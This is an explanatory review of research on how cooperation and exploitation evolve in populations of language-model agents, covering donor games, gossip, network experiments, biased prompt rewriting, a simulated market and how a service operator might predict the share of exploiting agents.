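Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derived conditions that show exactly where image scoring fails. Suppose that every reputation is either good or bad, that everyone agrees on it, and that donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones. A reputation lasts until its holder's next turn as a donor, and on average the holder is a recipient once before then. A good reputation is therefore worth one extra benefit, b, and helping pays if

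(chance of a good reputation after helping − chance after refusing) × b > c.

A norm is stable only if this inequality holds when the recipient is good and fails when the recipient is bad. Under image scoring, the recipient's reputation doesn't affect how observers judge the donor, so the left side is the same in both cases and an agent does best by treating all recipients alike. If b is twice c and observers misjudge one act in a hundred, the left side is 1.96c, so an agent does best by helping everyone, including free riders.

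A norm can avoid this by counting the refusal of a bad recipient as good, which theorists call justified punishment. Under all four norms in the table, helping a good recipient counts as good and refusing one counts as bad. The last column shows the average cooperation that Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) calculated for a population of 100 in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. Each member always helps, never helps or helps only good recipients, and members tend to copy those who earn more. Recipients gain five times what helpers give up.

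| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

These are long-run averages for populations that keep changing, so 51 percent does not mean that half of the agents are permanent cooperators. A norm can also be stable without being useful, as Shunning is. Under this norm, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether it helps or not, so it loses nothing by refusing, and bad reputations spread.

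A norm combines a way to judge agents with a way to act. If judgements may depend on the act and on both agents' reputations, there are 256 ways to judge and 16 ways to act, which makes 4,096 possible norms. Theorists single out eight of these, the "leading eight", under which almost everyone cooperates and no rare strategy can invade. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, all eight let a good donor refuse to help a bad recipient without losing its reputation, and let a bad donor regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient.

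A population may also lose the norms that protected it from exploiters. *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms* (Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues, 2017) describes simulations in which strict norms eliminated defectors and most agents then gradually moved to tolerant norms. When the researchers removed certain strict norms from the start, cooperation never emerged. A population that looks fully cooperative may therefore have few members left that would refuse to help an exploiter.

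Justified punishment depends on observers agreeing that the recipient was bad, because otherwise the refusal to help looks like free riding. In Pires and colleagues' model, a norm close to stern judging produces almost no cooperation when agents form private opinions, while one close to image scoring still produces a moderate amount. Okada finds that cooperation can survive private opinions if observers do not think worse of a donor for helping a bad recipient. Discriminating and indiscriminate helpers can then coexist in a lasting mix without exploiters, with enough discriminating helpers to keep free riders out.

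Pires and colleagues asked 21 language models to judge donors in 43,200 short scenarios to find out which norms the models apply. Nearly all approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, but they disagreed about whether refusing bad recipients was acceptable. Newer and larger versions tended to move from image scoring towards simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. GPT-4o was near simple standing but sometimes approved of donors who had refused good recipients, which was enough to keep cooperation low in the population model.

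### Ten generations of advice

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether a cooperative norm would develop if agents passed on written advice. They used three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each population had 12 agents running on the same model. Every agent started with 10 units and wrote a one-sentence strategy before playing.

Each game lasted 12 rounds, with agents alternating between donor and recipient. The donor chose how much to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never give anything back to its donor. The donor saw up to three earlier donations: what share of its resources the recipient, A, had given to B in the previous round, what B had given to C in the round before that, and what C had given in the round before that.

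The six agents with the most resources then survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, adapted those strategies to write their own, and joined the survivors for the next generation. Each population went through ten generations. Since recipients in the last round have an advantage, each generation played the game twice so that every agent was a last-round recipient once.

Over five runs per model, average final resources rose with Claude, fell with GPT-4o and barely changed with Gemini. Final resources exaggerate differences in generosity because donations double each time they are passed on. If every agent always gave half of its resources, each would finish with about 390 units. Giving three quarters would leave each with about 3,500, and giving everything would leave each with 30,720. One very generous population can therefore dominate an average over five runs.

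Cooperation rose sharply in three of the five Claude populations, where first-generation donations averaged 50, 53 and 54 percent, and failed in the two where they averaged 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold of initial cooperation below which a population ends in mutual defection. Such a threshold would make the populations bistable. Five runs are weak evidence for this, because even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failures would be the two least generous populations one time in ten. Several Gemini populations became more cooperative for a while and then collapsed, and all five GPT-4o populations declined.

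The strategies help explain these differences. A first-generation Claude agent opened by giving 40 percent, while one in the tenth generation opened with 62 percent. After that, the tenth-generation agent would "donate a weighted average" of the donations in the trace, weighting A's at 76 percent, B's at 19 and C's at 5, and add 19 percent, up to a limit of 89. If A had given less than 24 percent, the agent gave less, but never under 25 percent.

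If the added 19 percent means percentage points, a large population that followed this strategy would reach the limit in the third round and finish with about 9,700 units per agent. A lone agent that gave nothing would finish with about 5,400, so the strategy keeps out complete free riders. But an agent that always gave 64 percent would soon receive as much as one that gave 89 percent, and would finish with about 11,800.

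The strategy also doesn't allow for justified refusal. If A gave little to B, the donor gives A little, even if B was a free rider. B's own stinginess can only reduce the donation further. The strategy is close to image scoring and has the same weakness. An agent does well against it by giving 64 percent to everyone, and free riders could again exploit a population of such indiscriminate givers. The actual populations contained many different strategies, so this weakness is a reason to doubt that the norm would last, but it doesn't predict when the norm would fail.

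A tenth-generation GPT-4o strategy could hardly have led to cooperation. It first donated 6 percent, never gave more than 42 percent, and raised its donations only if someone in the trace had given more than 50 percent. If all agents followed it, none would ever see such a donation, so they would keep giving 6 percent and finish with about 14 units each.

Even in the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in only six of the ten generations, so selection did not clearly favour generosity. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* notes that the experiment cannot rule out the possibility that newcomers, rather than selection, made the advice more generous when they rewrote it.

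When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the trace to a single donation, cooperation grew less with Claude, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. Donors may need to know whom a recipient helped to be able to judge its conduct. But a longer trace also gives them more information about how generous the population is, which the Claude strategy above appears to use. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not alter the overall pattern for any model.

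In another variant, donors could punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 percent of encounters, and their final resources fell markedly. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65 percent, and their final resources changed little. Claude agents punished in only 0.06 percent, yet more of their populations became cooperative than without the option.

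If these figures cover all five runs, Claude agents punished about four times in 7,200 encounters, which can hardly have removed many free riders. The prompt included a warning that other agents might punish them, which may have made Claude agents more generous, but the improvement may also be chance because Claude's runs varied so much. Gemini's losses are easier to explain, since each unit an agent spends on punishment destroys three units in total, while refusing to donate destroys none.

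More generations might have exposed another weakness. Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents how long the game would last, but each prompt gave the current round number. A donation in round 12, the last round, cannot bring anything in return, so a strategy that happened to stop giving in that round would score higher. Selection could spread that strategy without any agent understanding why it worked, and then favour stopping in round 11.

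The results also don't show whether cooperators and exploiters can coexist. An average donation of 50 percent could come from agents that all give half or from a population in which half give everything and half give nothing. Because every population used a single model, an exploiter could appear only if that model wrote an exploitative strategy. A test of persistence would add free riders to a cooperative population and follow it for much longer. A longer run would have been affordable, since ten generations with Claude cost $10.21 and a hundred would have cost about $100.

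### Newer models and gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game without generations or selection. They tested eight models, most of them from 2025, and told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. Only the recipient saw what the donor did, and the game had no fixed end. Six of the eight models never helped. GPT-4o mini helped in 36 percent of rounds and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8 percent.

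The researchers then let recipients publish comments about donors, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperation rose to between 60 and 100 percent, depending on the model. It dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the comments with a 0 or 1 that had no agreed meaning. Reputation therefore depended on agents understanding one another's judgements as well as having information.

With Qwen3-235B, cooperation averaged 69 percent over five runs, with a standard error of 24 percentage points. An error this large implies that cooperation was nearly complete in some runs and nearly absent in others, so the average does not describe a mixed population. Both outcomes are possible in theory, because universal refusal to cooperate remains an equilibrium even when agents can gossip.

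Zhu and colleagues also added an exploiter that always refused to help, and the other agents gradually stopped helping it. In another test, two exploiters praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else, but with most models they still earned less than the regular agents. In those cases, users who copied the most successful agents would not have copied the exploiters, which suggests gossip can keep exploiters from spreading while they are rare.

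Zhu and colleagues criticise Vallinder and Hughes's earlier experiment for using a game of limited length, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. The criticism applies only partly, because the agents in that experiment did not know when the game would end. In Zhu and colleagues' own games with a known end, models built for reasoning mostly refused to help even when gossip was possible, while some chat models continued to cooperate.

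The 2024 ranking of providers may not hold for newer models either. In Zúñiga Bolívar's noiseless prisoner's dilemma, aggressive agents starting from a balanced population took over less often, on average across the three prompts, with GPT-5.4 Mini than with the newer Claude and Gemini models. But that game differed in letting agents retaliate directly, so the result does not show how GPT-5.4 Mini would treat strangers.

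### A hundred generations on networks

GPT-4o's donations to strangers declined within ten generations, but its agents kept cooperating in a 100-generation experiment where they met the same neighbours repeatedly. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, followed 50 GPT-4o agents that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on several kinds of network. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which evolved through copying and mutation. Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network.

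The network affected how steady cooperation was. Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many neighbours and most have few. It swung widely on complete networks, where everyone is connected to everyone else, and on stars, where every other agent is connected only to a central one. This is probably because changes spread quickly on both. On a star, a new prompt for the central agent immediately changes the game for the other 49 agents.

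The results also depended on the language of the prompts. Populations prompted in Hindi drifted towards defection, those prompted in French fluctuated most, and those prompted in English kept a balanced mix of strategies. A developer who tested a population only in English could therefore miss a decline in cooperation that occurs in another language.

The English populations come closest to a lasting mix, but it is unclear what maintains it. In a well-mixed population of 50 without mutation, chance alone would usually eliminate one of two equally successful types within a few dozen generations. Coexistence for 100 generations therefore suggests that something sustains the mix, but this could be the mutation that continued throughout. Stopping mutation halfway through a run would help to show whether mutation is responsible.

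On most of the networks, cooperation and fitness were positively correlated. If this means that cooperators earned more than defectors in the same generation, their share of a well-mixed population would still be growing unless mutation held it back. On a network, though, both types can persist with different average earnings, because agents in the middle of a cooperative cluster may earn a lot without ever competing with a defector.

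Other network experiments had less favourable results. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) reports that people cooperate more on fixed networks, while the language models it tested cooperated more in well-mixed populations and adjusted little to the network. In *NetworkGames* (2025), which gave agents different personalities, a few long-distance links let aggressive strategies reach and destabilise distant groups of cooperators, so links that help information spread can also help exploitation spread.

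How agents change strategies may matter as much as how they are connected. De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that their agents coordinated only when the simulation included evolutionary update rules, and that the network then affected how much the agents cooperated and how equally they shared the gains. They tested at most 80 agents for 50 steps, so their results provide little evidence about whether cooperation would last for hundreds of generations.

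### A thousand generations of personality descriptions

The longest of these experiments used an even older model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Suzuki and Arita (2024), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, gave each of 30 agents a personality description of about ten words, which served as its gene. From this description, the model generated a move for each of the 16 possible histories of the previous two rounds, and these moves became the agent's fixed strategy.

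In each generation, every agent played every other for 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and agents with higher average payoffs had more offspring. Each move had a 5 percent chance of flipping. Each description had a 5 percent chance of mutating, in which case the model rephrased it to sound either more cooperative or more selfish, at random. The payoff for mutual cooperation was 4 instead of the usual 3, so an agent that defected on a cooperator gained only 1 more in that round.

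In Suzuki and Arita's 15 runs of 1,000 generations, cooperation averaged only 31 percent, and the level was not stable. In the run they show in detail, cooperation stayed near 5 percent until about generation 300, then rose to 55 percent within about 50 generations. It peaked at about 75 percent around generation 850 and had dropped to 15 percent by generation 900.

When cooperation peaked, the most common description was "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success." Cooperation declined as the description "Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs" spread. A ten-generation experiment on this population could have shown either lasting cooperation or lasting exploitation, depending on when it began.

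Generations in the two experiments are not directly comparable, because Vallinder and Hughes introduced six new strategies per generation, while Suzuki and Arita's populations produced 1.5 mutations per generation on average. A ten-generation run in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment introduced 54 new strategies, about as many as mutation produced in 36 generations of Suzuki and Arita's. That is still far fewer than the roughly 300 generations that exploitation lasted in Suzuki and Arita's experiment before cooperation emerged.

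The way new types arise seems to affect the outcome. When Suzuki and Arita removed language, encoding the 16 moves directly and letting mutation flip one or two at a time, average cooperation rose to 50 percent and populations spent less time stuck in defection. With language, a small change of wording can alter many moves at once or none. Suzuki and Arita report identical strategies for "Values collaboration for personal gain and growth" and for the description that ended the cooperative peak, although one sounds much more cooperative than the other.

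Newer models may respond differently to such descriptions. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* found that agreeableness had the strongest influence on cooperation in every model tested. When the prompt described a personality, earlier models tended to cooperate more but became easier to exploit, while later models cooperated more selectively, particularly against exploitative opponents. Selective cooperation would make it harder for exploiters to invade a population, but the study did not include evolutionary selection.

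## How rewriting by the model shifts the mix

When Suzuki and Arita evolved personality descriptions, they randomly chose whether each mutation had to make a description more cooperative or more selfish. Someone who asks a model to rewrite a successful prompt usually gives no such instruction, so the direction of the change depends on the model. If its rewrites tend to be more generous or harsher than the originals, the population can shift in that direction even if agents of that kind earn no more than the others.

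Rewriting by a language model acts as biased mutation. Biological mutations are rare copying errors that occur whether or not they would help the organism. Evolutionary models often make mutations equally likely in every direction. For example, *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) gives a mutating type the same chance of becoming any other type. A language model may change every prompt it copies, and its training makes some changes more likely than others.

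### Where repeated rewriting leads

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, 2024) had six older models pass texts along chains of 50 rewrites, with no selection. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell to almost nothing whatever the original text was like. In general, texts converged more strongly when the instructions left the model more freedom. For two of the models, they also tested versions from before fine-tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Fine-tuning seemed to make texts converge more strongly on low toxicity, so training is probably part of the cause.

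The first rewrite in a chain may not predict the later ones. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B's versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's.

Rewriting can also narrow the range of variants, as Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) found in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had models repeatedly mutate small programs that steer an agent around a grid and kept every valid result, so selection played no part. Over 300 steps, 87 percent of their 150 main chains produced fewer than 20 different program structures, while a standard method that replaces random parts of a program produced about 143. Most of the models' changes only swapped details, such as "left" for "right".

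The number of structures a model produced depended heavily on the wording of the request. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 140 structures per chain when asked for "exploratory modifications" but fewer than two when asked for "a small mutation". The number varied as much between models as between prompts, from as few as one for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning.

A population may lack exploiters only because the model that rewrites its agents' prompts never writes an effective exploiter. Its cooperators might have no defence against an exploiter that another model wrote.

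Neither study measured cooperation. Four of the five models Huynh and colleagues tested contributed to the shared pool even when the risk of catastrophe was zero and contributing could only lower their payoff, which gives some reason to expect rewriting to favour cooperation. But these models were playing the game themselves, and a model that plays generously may not make other agents' strategies more generous when it rewrites them.

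### How a losing type can stay common

The replicator–mutator equation adds imperfect copying to the replicator equation:

x_i' = Σ_j x_j f_j q_ji − x_i φ

As before, x_i is the share of type i. The average payoff of type j is f_j, which may depend on the mix, and φ is the population's average payoff, Σ_j x_j f_j. The new term, q_ji, is the probability that a copy of type j is type i. For each j, these probabilities add up to 1, including q_jj, the probability of a faithful copy. The sum over j counts all new agents of type i, whatever type they were copied from, and subtracting x_i φ keeps the shares adding up to 1. If every copy is faithful, the right side becomes x_i(f_i − φ), as in the replicator equation.

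*Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (Balabanova, Duong and Han, 2025) includes another term for agents that change type without copying anyone, like the users in Willis and colleagues' group games who sometimes changed attitude at random. That term pulls all types towards equal shares, whereas biased rewriting by the model can pull the population towards any mix.

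Suppose that exploiters earn 10 percent less than cooperators in every mix. When users copy a cooperator, 5 percent of the copies turn out to be exploiters, while copies of exploiters are always exploiters. Let x be the share of cooperators, and set their payoff to 1 and the exploiters' to 0.9. The average payoff is then 0.9 + 0.1x, and the equation for cooperators becomes

x' = 0.95x − x(0.9 + 0.1x) = 0.1x(0.5 − x).

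Cooperators decline when they make up more than half of the population and grow when they make up less, so both types settle at 50 percent. The exploiters' share at that point equals the fraction of copied cooperators that turn into exploiters (0.05) divided by the exploiters' disadvantage (0.10). If that fraction were only 0.01, exploiters would settle at 10 percent.

The mix is a mutation–selection balance, because it lasts even though exploiters always earn 10 percent less than cooperators. Exploiters return if someone removes them, as they would in a mix held in place by payoffs. If each generation completely replaces the previous one, a population of pure cooperators will contain 29 percent exploiters after ten generations, and an observer might wrongly conclude that exploiters were earning more. Comparing earnings would distinguish the two cases, since both types earn the same at the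 resting point of a mix held by payoffs. Another test would be to copy prompts word for word, which would make exploiters fall from half the population to below 1 percent in about 44 generations.

If 12 percent of copied cooperators turned into exploiters, cooperators would disappear despite earning more, because their higher payoff would not make up for the losses. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) calls the point at which mutation overwhelms selection the error threshold.

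The bias can also favour cooperators. Suppose instead that cooperators earn 10 percent less than exploiters, but that 8 percent of copied exploiters turn into cooperators and no copied cooperators turn into exploiters. Cooperators then settle at 80 percent. In the public goods game that Balabanova and colleagues analysed without rewards or punishments, contributors never settled above one half when mutation was equally likely in both directions. If cooperators earn less than exploiters but still form a large majority, that would therefore suggest that the rewriting is biased.

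However, a bias towards kindness may not protect cooperation for long. In Nowak's simulations of a repeated game with 1,000 agents and strong selection, the population cooperated nearly all the time when between 0.5 and 5 percent of agents mutated per generation. Mutation helped because it kept many strategies in the population, which slowed the drift towards strategies too lenient to resist defectors. The mutant strategies were random, with a deliberate bias towards extreme strategies but not towards kind ones. Rewrites that were similar to one another and consistently more forgiving could instead speed up the drift until a defector could invade.

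### Generosity in the donor game

Rewriting could explain much of the difference between models in the donor game of Vallinder and Hughes. In the best run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best run with GPT-4o they were often less generous. The average donation rose by 4.35 percent per generation with Claude and fell by 1.65 percent with GPT-4o. Newcomers made up half of each new generation, so even without selection, rewrites 8.7 percent more generous than the originals could have produced Claude's rise, and rewrites 3.3 percent less generous could have produced GPT-4o's decline.

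The evidence that selection favoured generosity is weaker. Survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six of ten generations with Claude and two of ten with GPT-4o. If generosity made no difference to survival and generations were independent, six or more such generations would occur 38 percent of the time, and two or fewer about 5 percent. Selection may therefore have contributed to GPT-4o's decline, but little evidence suggests it caused Claude's rise.

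Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the two causes, because an agent's donations depend on what its partners have done. A newcomer may give more only because the population has become more generous. They suggest comparing new agents' strategies in a population that stays the same.

The newcomers also had a reason to change the advice, because their prompt included the survivors' scores and an instruction to think about what would succeed. A more generous rewrite could therefore reflect a bias from training or a judgement that generosity would succeed. Changing the donation multiplier did not affect the overall pattern, which fits a fixed bias slightly better, since a judgement should change with the payoffs. But a population gains from donations at every multiplier tested, so the model could have reached the same judgement each time.

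The same uncertainty applies to the GPT-4o populations in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*. Their cooperation lasted for 100 generations, perhaps because selection favoured it or because mutation tended to make prompts more cooperative.

### A market with a neutral condition

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Pilgrim and colleagues, shows how an experiment can separate selection from biased rewriting. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts. In every round, all agents received the same arithmetic problem, which combined two products of five-digit numbers.

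Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent with a negative balance went bankrupt and left the population. Its replacement got a rewritten version of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable agents, chosen at random.

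Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did the rewriting, but its instructions were only to introduce variation and did not mention scores or payment rules. The agents did not know the rules either, and had no memory of earlier rounds. This removes the ambiguity of the donor game, because neither the agents nor the rewriting model could work out which behavior would earn more.

In the neutral condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The table shows averages over ten runs per condition.

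| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Without any selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, about half as much as in the market that fined errors. This rise was not statistically significant after correction for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.12, or 0.04 uncorrected). With only ten runs, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the rewriting was unbiased. Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out a bias towards more elaborate prompts, which would raise both accuracy and token use.

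They therefore compared the final rounds of each market with those of the neutral condition. Accuracy was significantly higher where errors incurred fines, and both accuracy and token use were significantly lower where tokens cost money. The higher token use in the market with fines did not differ significantly from that in the neutral condition, so rewriting alone may explain it.

The neutral condition replaced 48 agents per run. About as many went bankrupt in the market where tokens cost money, but only about 19 did in the market where errors incurred fines. The market with fines therefore had less rewriting than the neutral condition, so selection probably caused more of its rise in accuracy than the 27-point difference suggests.

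In the market that charged for tokens, comparing only the first and last rounds would underestimate the effect of selection. Accuracy fell 27 points from its starting level but ended 57 points below that of the neutral populations. If rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, selection also had to counteract that tendency.

Even in the last round, agents there wrote 160 tokens on average, although any answer over 100 tokens loses money. This could be another mutation–selection balance, in which wordy agents go bankrupt while rewriting produces new ones. The 25 rounds may also have been too few for token use to fall further.

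### Traits that change together

Accuracy collapsed even though the charge for tokens did not depend on it. Agents that wrote more also tended to answer correctly, because writing out intermediate steps helps a model with arithmetic. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create the connection. Biologists call such traits correlated, and selection on one also changes the other. The surviving prompts, which included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", saved tokens by suppressing the calculations that produced correct answers.

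Cooperation could change in the same way if it were correlated with a trait that users pay for. For example, the later Claude strategies in the donor game calculated a weighted average of three earlier donations before deciding how much to give. If users preferred cheaper agents, selection might favour shorter strategies that treated every recipient alike. Free riders could then exploit the population even though no user had wanted a more lenient or more selfish assistant. The arithmetic experiment shows that such a side effect is possible, but not that cooperation is correlated with token use.

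Selection also reduced the number of founding lineages, the lines of descent from the 20 original agents. An average of 6.7 lineages survived in the neutral condition, 5.1 where errors were fined and 1.3 where tokens cost money. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Their prompts still differed from the founder's, because each descendant got a rewritten version. But anything else in the founder's prompt could have spread with the trait that kept its descendants solvent. In a cooperation experiment, a norm might spread to every agent because it was in the same prompt as a successful way of saving tokens.

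Agents in the same run are also similar because they share ancestors, so they are not independent observations. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore treated each run as one observation when they tested for changes over time.

The agents never interacted, and each agent's income depended only on its own answers, so the experiment cannot show how cooperators and exploiters would affect one another. A cheap wrong answer earned the same however many other agents gave one, so payoffs could not stabilise a mix as they do in the snowdrift game. The possible bias towards elaborate prompts is also not evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would make a strategy more or less generous.

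### A control for cooperation experiments

A cooperation experiment could use the same kind of neutral condition. Agents would play the usual games, and the same model would rewrite their strategies with the same instructions, but the researchers would choose survivors and parents at random, replacing as many agents per generation as in the condition with selection. In the donor game, they would also need to shuffle the scores that newcomers see, since the model could still use accurate scores to tell which strategies had worked. If donations rose as quickly in this condition as in the original one, selection would not be needed to explain the rise among Claude agents.

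To measure the bias directly, researchers would need to test each strategy and its rewrite against the same fixed set of partners and classify both by their behavior rather than their descriptions. If each rewrite of a cooperative strategy had a 5 percent chance of producing an exploiter, 1,000 rewrites would produce about 50 exploiters, give or take 7. Researchers would also have to rewrite exploiters to find out how many become cooperators. They could then put these rates and the measured payoffs into the replicator–mutator equation and compare its prediction with the mix that evolves.

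Longer chains would show where a small bias eventually leads. Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the original. If the line for donations were 48 percentage points plus 0.2 times the original donation, a strategy that gave 10 percent would give 50 percent after one chain and 58 percent after a second, and strategies would converge on 60 percent from any starting point.

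An experiment that compares different kinds of selection still needs the neutral condition. In the work that Huynh and colleagues cite, prompts stayed prosocial under group selection but not under individual selection. If the rewriting was the same in both cases, selection must have caused the difference. But the comparison does not show whether prompts would have stayed prosocial or become selfish without any selection.

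To find out whether payoffs alone can maintain a mix, researchers could keep selection but copy strategies word for word. The population would have to be much larger than the donor game's 12 agents, because chance could soon eliminate either type in a group that small.

The experiment would also need more than the five runs per model that Vallinder and Hughes had. With five runs, the test that Pilgrim and colleagues used to compare the first and last rounds cannot give a p-value below 0.06, even if all five runs change in the same direction. Ten runs can give a p-value as low as 0.002, but they were not enough to establish whether the 29-point rise under neutral copying was real.

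## Predicting the mix among deployed agents

In a simulation, researchers can copy prompts word for word, replace agents at random and restart a population from a different mix. The operator of a live service can do little of this and has to use measurements to predict how the mix will change. On the service that many assistants share, cooperators limit their requests when it is busy, while exploiters send as many as they can. The operator wants to know whether exploiters will take over, disappear or settle at a stable share.

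### What the operator has to measure

The operator needs a list of the agent types in use, defined by what the agents do. The operator can use request logs to separate accounts that slow down when the service is crowded from accounts that speed up. The operator also has to measure how common each type is by its users or traffic, since a prompt has no effect if nobody runs it.

The next step is to compare payoffs. Suppose that when nearly everyone holds back, a cooperator finishes 10 jobs an hour and an exploiter 14. When nearly everyone exploits, the service is slow and they finish 3 and 5. The outcome depends on the exploiter's lead over a cooperator at these two extremes, here 4 and 2 jobs an hour. Exploiters lead in both cases, so they take over. The table shows how different rules could change the two leads, assuming that the lead changes linearly between the extremes.

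| Rule | Exploiter's lead when exploiters are rare | Exploiter's lead when exploiters are common | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | +4 | +2 | Exploiters take over |
| Charge for rejected requests | +4 | −1 | Stable mix, 20% cooperators |
| Slow down accounts far above the average | −2 | +2 | Bistability, threshold 50% cooperators |
| Slow down accounts above a fixed quota | −2 | −2 | Cooperators take over |

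If a service charges for rejected requests, exploiters pay almost nothing while it is quiet but pay for many failed attempts when it is crowded. Slowing down accounts that use far more than the average works only while exploiters are rare, because once they are common, their own use raises the average. A fixed quota avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the average.

The operator can't tell from records of the present mix which row of the table applies. If 80 percent of users are cooperators, exploiters lead by 3.6 jobs with no limits and by 3 jobs with the charge, but they would eventually take over with no limits and settle into a stable mix with cooperators under the charge. To tell the cases apart, the operator would have to split users at random into pools with separate capacity, and set the defaults so that cooperators dominate one pool and exploiters another. If the output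 of individual users has a standard deviation of 10 jobs, each pool would need about 800 users of each type for a lead of one job to be twice its standard error.

The mix also depends on who shares capacity with whom. Suppose there are no limits and a third of users share a pool only with their own type, perhaps because the operator groups customers by past use. The other users share pools with a random mix. Cooperators then benefit from one another's restraint often enough to survive, and the population settles at 25 percent cooperators. If more than four ninths of users are grouped with their own type, cooperators take over. An operator who knew the payoffs exactly but assumed random pools would predict that exploiters take over in both cases.

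How fast the mix changes depends on how often users compare assistants and what they can see when they do. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who imitate one another, assuming that people can tell each other roughly how satisfied they are. A real user may know only that jobs have been slow lately, not whether another assistant would have done better.

New arrivals can keep a losing type in the population, so the operator has to record how many accounts start as exploiters each month separately from how many switch. Bans reduce the exploiters' share only if they remove exploiters at a higher rate than cooperators. If imitation increases the number of exploiters by 5 percent a month relative to cooperators, the percentage of exploiters banned each month has to exceed the percentage of cooperators banned by mistake by more than about 5 percentage points for the exploiters' share to fall.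 Banned users who return under new names count as arrivals.

### Stakes, prompts and fixed habits

These calculations treat a type as a rule that stays the same when the stakes change. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested this assumption with five models, each playing ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The payoffs were penalties that the agents had to keep low. The researchers multiplied them by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves every comparison between moves unchanged, and ran 10,000 games in five languages. Depending on the factor, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 to 91 percent of its moves, GPT-5.4 Nano in 44 to 68 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 68 to 87 percent. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B varied by less than 10 percentage points.

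For comparison, the researchers calculated what would happen among 100 agents that imitate one another's strategies. Higher stakes widen the payoff gaps that imitators respond to. With the selection strength they used, an agent copies a peer who is one point ahead 52 percent of the time. If all payoffs are ten times larger, that lead becomes ten points and the agent copies the peer 73 percent of the time. At payoff multipliers of 0.25 and above, constant defection had a long-run share of 45 to 100 percent, and its share was higher at the largest stakes than at the smallest in all eighty parameter settings. Only 26 to 31 percent of the models' records at those multipliers resembled constant defection. Across all five models combined, such records became rarer as the stakes grew, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

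The researchers call this contrast descriptive because nobody was selecting among the models, so it doesn't refute the evolutionary prediction. In the same market, higher stakes could make some models more cooperative and also make users quicker to abandon an assistant that loses money by cooperating. Predicting the mix requires measuring both effects at the stakes users face.

The study gives a stronger reason not to infer an agent's type from its prompt. At every level of stakes, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated less when the prompt told them they were cooperative than when it told them they were selfish. For Qwen, the difference was 91 percentage points at the two lowest levels and 68 points at the others, so an operator who classified Qwen agents by their prompts would have mistaken exploiters for cooperators. In all five models, an agent's move depended more on its own previous move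 than on its partner's, so the reciprocity that protects cooperators in theory may be weak in practice.

Huynh and colleagues found that models may also fail to respond to changes in a game that should affect their choices. In their game, players contribute to a shared pool under a risk of catastrophe. A group does best if each player contributes nothing when the risk is below one half, and 20 of their 40 units when it is above. Each model played with copies of itself at eleven levels of risk. Four of the five models contributed about as much when the risk was below one half as when it was above. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups reached the contribution target at a risk of 90 percent, and none did at 10 percent.

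The table gives the average contribution per player, first with the original prompt and then with a neutral prompt that told the model to care only about its own final payoff.

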